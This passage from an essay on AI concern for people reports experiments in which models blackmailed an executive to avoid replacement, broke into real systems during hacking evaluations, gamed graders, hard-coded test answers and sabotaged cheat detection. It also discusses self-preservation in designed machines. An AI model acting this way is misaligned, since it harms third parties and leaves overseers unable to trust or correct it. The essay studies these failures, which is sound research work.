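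This is good evidence against a single evil character that takes complete control, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because a character might appear in only some conversations. Li and colleagues also find that the original model's activations predict where the harm will appear, so on either account much of it depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Stories about evil machines

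Language models are also trained on many stories about AI, which may help explain why Claude Opus 4, in a 2025 test by Anthropic, blackmailed the executive who planned to replace it. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic later blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models used blackmail in up to 96% of tests.

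*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had tools and could send emails by itself. At the time, most of Claude's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary conversations. The researchers think that Claude, with little training for such a situation, treated it as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character.

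They then took a pretrained network and trained it further on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fiction about AIs behaving well, before teaching it to hold conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

In a different set of experiments, showing a model examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in situations nearly identical to the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour at least as much.

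These experiments show that stories can change what a model does in such a test. They don't quite show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because stories could reduce it even if something else was the cause. The direct test would be to pretrain one model with stories about evil AI and another without them.

Anthropic's models have scored zero on the blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

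The blackmail wasn't malicious. In one example, the AI's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it couldn't do so after being shut down, and that the executive's affair gave it leverage. It would have had no reason to threaten him if he had cancelled the shutdown. The models in these tests behaved like HAL 9000, which kills astronauts who threaten its mission, rather than the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which keeps the last five humans alive for over a century to torture them.

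### Break-ins without ill will

In 2026, Claude models harmed real organizations by breaking into their systems during hacking exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three such cases, and Anthropic found a fourth in August.

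Claude Mythos 5 caused the worst of these incidents. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation.

At first Anthropic took such statements largely at face value. In its September assessment, it withdrew that judgement and faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, since they kept interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

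The investigators reran parts of the exercises with changed evidence, which is a good test for malice. Someone who wants to hurt people should become more eager after learning that the victims are real, just as the malicious man in the Milgram example lost interest when he learned that the victim was an actor. An indifferent agent should carry on as before, and one with enough concern should stop.

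None of the models became more eager to attack. Mythos 5 behaved much the same as evidence grew that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, but kept going in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. It was much less likely to attack when there were hints that it didn't have permission.

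The formula for *U* helps to interpret Mythos 5's behaviour. Let *G* be what the agent gains by finishing the exercise, *H* the harm to a real victim and *p* the probability that the victim is real. The agent carries on if:

*G* > *a* × *p* × *H*

An indifferent agent, with *a* = 0, carries on even when *p* is 1. An agent that carries on at *p* = 0.5 but stops at *p* = 1 must have an *a* between *G*/*H* and 2*G*/*H*. Mythos 5 seems to have been closer to this second agent, with a weak restraint that failed whenever there was room for doubt. The restraint may not have been concern for anyone, because a rule against attacking real companies would have had the same effect. The model also habitually explained away evidence, which kept *p* low, so it seldom had to choose between carrying on and obeying the restraint.

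In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The result therefore does not show what they would do to a real company.

Some failures of this kind don't come from caring too little. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, and models that coached whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower may be showing more concern for outsiders than its operator wanted.

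### From imitating people to pleasing a grader

Byrnes expects AI to become ruthless as learning from reward replaces imitation. Some evidence now exists about how reinforcement learning affects a language model's motives. In this kind of training, a grader, which may be another model or an automatic check, scores the model's output. A model motivated to help its users and one motivated to get a high score will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helping.

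Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader likes a certain style of programming and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, like the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then set both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated:

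grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if both copies ignore the grader and the other party.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's preference between users and other parties changed little. As expected, the gap also rose, from 33 points to 86, in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat.

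The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty as with the harmless preference about programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. The early version was much less sensitive to this.

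A model that behaves this way is indifferent to the supervisor, at least in that test, because the promise influences its behavior only if it affects the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in current systems increasingly takes this form. Its examples include models that write the expected answers directly into a program so that it passes its tests, which involves no hostility toward anyone.

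In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. Similarly, training models to write insecure code had a different effect once doing so no longer implied a dishonest assistant. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

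Cheating is a poor measure of indifference to people, because someone who cheats on a task may still care about others. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always erode good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues followed their earlier training with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the earlier improvements lasted and the models' behaviour improved further. Anthropic investigated the origin of the biased reasoning behind the break-ins and found that it did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and that adding more training in good behaviour made it rarer. The o3 result comes from a run aimed at ability alone, so it is better evidence about what happens by default than about finished products.

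### Replies that sound compassionate

The training text also contains a great deal of sympathy, and language models are good at writing it. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. Health professionals who didn't know which answers came from ChatGPT rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers who wrote about 50 words per answer, while ChatGPT wrote about 200.

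In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht ran four experiments in which 556 people read short descriptions of someone's experience, along with replies from GPT-4 and from humans. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders or when participants knew which replies came from an AI. They also thought the AI's replies conveyed more understanding and care.

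The raters were onlookers, and someone in distress may want something else. In nine studies with more than 6,000 people, also published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave participants AI-written replies and told some participants that a human had written the replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed this. Some preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI's immediately. People seem to value sympathy more when they think someone has made the effort to feel it.

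Neither kind of study can show whether an AI has concern for anyone. Developers often train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate warm replies highly, so a model can learn to write them without giving any weight to the reader's welfare. The crisis responder whose replies were rated lower might still show concern by staying on the phone until four in the morning. Batson's students showed concern by taking electric shocks for Elaine, and the rats that spared their neighbours gave up a sugar pellet, but a model gives up nothing by writing a compassionate paragraph.

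A better test would make kindness lower the model's score. Researchers could adapt Højmark's method by convincing one copy of a model that the grader rewards comforting users and another that it rewards getting rid of them quickly. If both copies still comforted users, that would be evidence of something like concern. If only the first did, it would be comforting them to get a higher score.

Emergent misalignment is another reason for caution about these ratings, because a high rating describes only the character the model is playing at the time. GPT-4o could write a kind message to a worried user, but fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it recommend a hitman.

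### Whether it is only role-play

Boudry regards the blackmail as role-play, and much of the evidence supports that description. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as a story. The strongest villain feature in Gemma 3 responds to requests to play an evil assistant, and when Vetter and colleagues strengthened it, the model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. Even after the training in Claude's principles, models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

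The Next Web (2026) replies that this makes no difference to Kyle, the executive in the blackmail test, who receives the same letter whether the model wanted to survive or was copying a character who did. This is plainly right about harm. Mythos 5's stated belief that the companies it broke into were imaginary did not reduce the harm to them. The belief made that harm more likely, because a model can excuse harmful actions if it thinks their targets aren't real.

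The objection still matters for predicting what a model will do. If the villain is a role, the model's behaviour should depend on the script. Changing the AI's name did change how often it misbehaved, whereas a human blackmailer is unlikely to stop because someone calls him by another name. Adding better stories also changed how often the AI misbehaved.

The word "role-play" can also mislead, because it suggests an actor who exists apart from the role. An actor playing Iago has his own wishes, which stop him from harming the actor who plays Othello. A language model may have nothing comparable behind the character. While the model is playing a character, that character determines which emails the model sends and which systems it breaks into, and the only reliable restraint may be a different character.

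Researchers have so far seen malice mostly in what models say. In the blackmail and break-in cases, the models did harm as a means to something else, and the bad advice to the bored user came in a single reply with no sign of a plan. A malicious model would have to keep choosing to harm someone over doing its task, and try another way when the first one failed. These experiments don't rule out that a model acting as a villain would do this if it had tools and enough time, and most tests for emergent misalignment end after one answer.

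## Proposals to build empathy or care into AI

If a language model behaves well only while it plays a decent character, developers have reason to look for a source of good behavior that depends less on the role. The best-known suggestion comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI.

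### Mothers and guardrails

Hinton expects capable AI agents to try to stay alive and gain control, and to find ways around anyone who tries to keep them submissive. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. In Toronto in spring 2026, he again proposed building AIs that care about people, and added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

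A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can cry until she comes, but she decides what to do next, and a toddler who screams at the sight of a needle still gets vaccinated. A maternal AI might keep people safe but give them little say in their own lives. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described an AI that wants humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

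Boran (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Boran calls Hinton's proposal sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural in women. She also points out that the idea of maternal instinct is disputed. Hrdy, for example, has described many societies in which mothers with too little help abandoned their newborns.

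Hinton argues that the instinct would last. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. In the same way, he said, most AIs that care about people would not want to remove that care, because they would not want people to die. That reluctance would protect care from deliberate removal, but a system that rewrites its own code to run faster could still lose it by accident. By October 2026, Hinton was asking whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that survives such rewriting, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

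LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of an approach he himself had promoted for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes LeCun's "objective-driven AI", which can act only toward goals its designers give it and only within hard-wired guardrails. These range from simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife, to broad ones, such as submission to humans and empathy. LeCun compares the guardrails to instincts that evolved in animals. He notes that parental instincts also lead many animals to protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

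A machine could follow a rule about handling a kitchen knife safely by discarding every plan in which its arm moves quickly near a person. To follow a rule about empathy, it would need a reliable way to tell from cameras and conversations how each plan would affect people's lives, which nobody knows how to write down. Hard-wiring the empathy rule would stop the machine from changing it, but would not help if the machine misjudged who was suffering. Submission and empathy can also conflict, as when a landlord orders a robot to put a sick tenant out in the snow.

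Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build maternal instincts into AI. The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks nobody could build them in a computer. In Boran's summary, Thagard argues that human mothers' care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. The research on voles supports part of this, since voles stopped comforting one another when researchers blocked oxytocin in one brain region. That shows how care arises in voles, but not whether another mechanism could also produce it.

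Whether simulated care is good enough depends on what the machine simulates. If it reliably gives up its other goals to help people, including when nobody is watching, it has concern for them, whatever it is made of. If it only writes what a caring person would write, Boran is right that this doesn't guarantee how it will act once its incentives change.

### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers accept that care depends on a body and want to give machines something like one. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines that must keep their internal states within safe limits, as animals do with temperature and blood sugar. According to Wyrick's *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), they argued that this would make machines vulnerable much as living things are, and might lead to empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who warned about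 "sociopathic" machines in 2023, also want the machine to use its own states to model those of other beings.

A simple formula shows what this requires. Suppose a robot works best at a certain temperature, and let *s* be how many degrees it is from that temperature. Let *t* be the same for a companion. The robot acts to keep this total low:

distress = *s*² + *w* × *t*²

Squaring makes large departures count much more than small ones. If *w* is 0.5 and the companion is 6 degrees too hot, the companion's state adds 0.5 × 36 = 18 to the robot's distress. To cool the companion completely, the robot would let itself get about 4 degrees too hot, because that adds only 4² = 16. If *w* is zero, the robot would do nothing to cool the companion.

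Making the robot vulnerable adds only the *s*² term. If the robot used its own states to work out how hot the companion is, it would gain only cognitive empathy. Millidge might expect some of the robot's dislike of overheating to extend automatically to the companion's overheating, but Byrnes would expect further learning to remove this effect. Designers would therefore have to supply *w* themselves, and if they know how to do that, it is less clear why they need the *s*² term.

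The *s*² term also has a drawback. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off, so it has no reason to resist once the coffee arrives. A robot that values its own condition as a terminal goal always has a reason to protect itself, which also undermines Boudry's suggestion of giving machines goals that lapse when a task ends. Changing the robot's task would remove instrumental self-protection but not the terminal kind, so the drawback remains even if capable machines will protect themselves anyway, as Hinton expects.

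Designers could reduce the problem by making the machine averse to damage but not to being switched off. People who fear injury still accept a general anaesthetic, but they do so because they expect to wake up. A machine that expected its owners to scrap it while it was off would have a reason to object to being switched off.

Self-preservation may be an acceptable risk in a small laboratory robot that can't stop anyone from unplugging it. It is too dangerous in a system powerful enough to resist shutdown, unless the system also gives great weight to other beings and its designers can verify this. A machine built to feel its own vulnerability might also suffer. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial suffering.

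### A reward function with other people in it

Byrnes looks for *w* in the human brain. He thinks the brain has an inborn reward function that makes pain bad and makes food good when one is hungry, and that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem adds other people to it. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds. They depend on whether the brain has classed someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about oneself:

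| | The person is thinking about something else | The person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval reward makes people feel good when friends or people they admire think well of them, and bad when those people blame or dislike them. Schadenfreude reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and provocation reward makes people want to pick fights with enemies.

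The circuit responds when someone thinks of another person as a person, and more strongly if that person seems important. Byrnes now calls this response the "social attention reflex". It also has to work when the other person is out of sight, and Byrnes uses a spider to explain how it might. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one hidden behind the sofa. If only the detector produced punishment, a frightened person could stop it by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain also learns to predict when the detector would respond, and that these predictions trigger real rewards and punishments. A woman can therefore feel bad about a friend in hospital in another country.

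This would solve the puzzle Byrnes left in *Against empathy-by-default*, where further learning seemed bound to remove empathy. In the earlier example, an animal's learned dislike of a companion's pain fell from −5 to zero. Suppose instead that an inborn circuit gives watching a companion's pain a value of −3. Learning will settle on −3 for "someone is in pain" and −7 for "I am in pain". These still add up to −10 for the animal's own pain, and the −3 for a companion's pain lasts because it is an accurate prediction.

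Sympathy reward fails whenever the circuit does not respond. Byrnes gives five ways this can happen. People may:

- not think about the sufferer at all
- fail to see the sufferer as a person, for example by attending to a deformity and not the face
- see the sufferer as an enemy
- see the sufferer as unimportant
- believe that the sufferer is doing fine

These mistakes are often motivated. People have a reason to look away, as the woman on the train did when she changed carriages, or to decide that the sufferer doesn't count. On this account, dehumanization is partly a way to escape the discomfort of sympathy. An AI with the same kind of reward would have the same motive, and might be much better at controlling what it notices.

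Sympathy can also do harm even when it works as intended. By itself, it would motivate people to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink or to force a lobotomy on someone. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, since people don't want their friends to hate them for it. If he is right, an AI with strong sympathy reward and no approval reward could resemble the system that drugs its user by force, except that it would care how the user felt.

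Approval reward can also fail, because it motivates people to seek status and follow norms, including bad ones. Looking kind can be easier than being kind, as Batson's students showed when they tossed a coin to seem fair and then took the better task anyway. An AI motivated by approval might learn to manage its reputation, much as later versions of o3 became more sensitive to what the grader would reward. Human approval reward offers some protection, because people can feel ashamed just by imagining what others would think of a secret act. A developer would have to reproduce this response to imagined disapproval too.

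Byrnes hopes that understanding why people are nice to their friends and families could help developers build something similar into future AIs, if those AIs work enough like human brains. This is the most detailed proposal for giving AI a source of concern for others, but much of it is still conjecture. The circuit consists of hypothesized groups of brain cells, and nobody has tested a reward function based on it in a capable AI. The proposal also fits today's language models poorly, because Byrnes has in mind a brain that keeps learning from its rewards throughout life.

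### Training a model to treat Bob like itself

Other researchers have tried to change existing models directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) drew on empathy research suggesting that unusually altruistic people respond more similarly to their own and others' distress than most people do. They reasoned that a model must represent itself and another person differently to deceive that person, so making those internal representations more similar might make the model more honest.

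They trained models on pairs of short prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has that goal and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activations at one layer of the network, then used gradient descent to reduce the difference between them:

loss = (1/*n*) × Σ (*A*self − *A*other)²

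Here *A*self and *A*other are the activations for the two prompts, and the sum runs over all *n* numbers in each list. If the lists were (2, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1), the loss would be (0 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 1.7. The loss is zero when the lists are identical. The formula has no term for honesty, and the prompts contain no information about what is in any room.

The main test gave the model a scenario in which it and Bob both wanted to steal an expensive object, and told it which of two rooms held the object. Bob asked where the object was, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with a cheap object instead. They also tried two other scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape from a locked room.

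| Model (size in billions of adjustable settings) | Deception before | After a request to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys (78) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob almost every time in the two other stories. The training therefore carried over well in the larger models but poorly in Mistral, which kept lying in nearly every treasure hunt. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, the two smaller models always identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. The larger models lost about half a point or less on a 10-point test of general ability.

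Carauleanu and colleagues also used a similar loss to train a simple agent that had earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. It then behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it still earned rewards for deception.

These effects are large, but it is less clear that greater overlap caused them. In Gemma 2, the average difference between self and other fell in one of the two main kinds of layer but did not change in the other. The researchers also didn't compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers, which might have worked equally well. The loss pushes the two sets of activations toward each other, so it could in principle have made the model lie to itself as readily as to Bob. There still needs to be an explanation for why it consistently made models more honest.

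The test also measures honesty, which is different from concern. A kind person might well lie to a burglar, and telling Bob the truth helps him steal. The method also might not last in a more capable AI, which would know that it and its user are different and might learn to treat them differently again. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods, which would be a much better test of its value.

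In a dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick asked whether this kind of overlap can appear without a special loss. Wyrick trained small networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad, in which losing energy stood in for distress. Some networks developed patterns that were active both when their own character was in distress and when the other was. This happened when the two characters' fortunes were linked and the network was about the right size. A network that is too large can memorize each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse the same parts for both characters.

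This result supports part of *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, which predicts that shared representations will arise because they are efficient. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the game rewarded cooperation. A network could represent the other character's distress and still help only because helping was the right answer. Large language models also have far more capacity than these networks, but they have far more to learn.

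Companies have also begun to ask for care explicitly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, so care accompanies it somewhat as empathy accompanies submission in LeCun's design. Anthropic's experiments suggest that training on such descriptions can improve behaviour in tests. But a description can't establish a model's actual motives, and further training can easily bring out a different character, as emergent misalignment shows.

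### When the sign is wrong

An AI that registers people's suffering strongly could set out to increase it if something reversed its response, whereas an AI that doesn't register suffering couldn't. Human brains seem capable of this reversal. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit produces compassion for friends and spite toward enemies, so someone's pain becomes welcome once the brain classes them as an enemy. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* proposes that people feel others' emotions through the circuits that register their own, and that this stops when they see someone as an enemy. Byrnes's circuit is more worrying because it makes *a* in *U* negative, for example changing it from 0.5 to −0.5, instead of only reducing it to 0.

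An AI modelled on this circuit might class people as enemies because they tried to switch it off or retrain it. A programming error like OpenAI's reversed reward could make an AI act against people even if it did not class them as enemies. Yudkowsky has argued for keeping an AI's design far from any that could produce a fate worse than death. This is a reason not to give an AI a detailed measure of human welfare, because a single sign error could make it work to reduce that welfare.

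Whether indifference is safer depends on how likely a reversal is and how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful caring AI is worth 100, an indifferent one that kills everyone is worth −100, and a malicious one that keeps people alive to torture them is worth −10,000. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt to build a caring AI produces the malicious one. The attempt is worth making if:

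100 × (1 − *q*) − 10,000 × *q* > −100

This holds when *q* is below about 2%. If people could instead keep the indifferent AI under control and get work worth 50 from it, *q* would have to be below about 0.5%. The case for indifference is therefore strongest for machines that people can contain or that don't need to deal with people, such as a program that proves theorems.

The case for giving AI even flawed empathy is that most flaws weaken empathy rather than reverse it. Of the five failures Byrnes lists, only seeing someone as an enemy makes their suffering attractive. The others leave an AI with too little concern or none, which is no worse than building it without concern. If an AI with wide powers faced a situation its rules didn't cover, even partial concern for people would give it some reason to stop, whereas indifference would leave it with no restraint.

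Developers also don't have to copy the human circuit. Humans evolved with enemies to fight, but a nursing robot has no need to enjoy anyone's pain, so its designers could leave out the friend-or-enemy setting and keep *a* from falling below zero. That would prevent a reversal caused by classing patients as enemies, but not one caused by an error in the code that measures how patients feel.

Designers could also aim for concern without shared distress. Bloom prefers this in people, and in Boston Review he calls empathy "a poor guide" to doing good. Concern of this kind would remove the motive to look away from suffering, but any AI that gives weight to people's welfare could still give it negative weight and so favor harming them. For an AI that acts freely among people and that nobody can reliably contain, a limited concern that designers can inspect and test still seems better than indifference.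 But the designers would need good evidence that this concern is very unlikely to reverse, and none of these proposals yet provides it.
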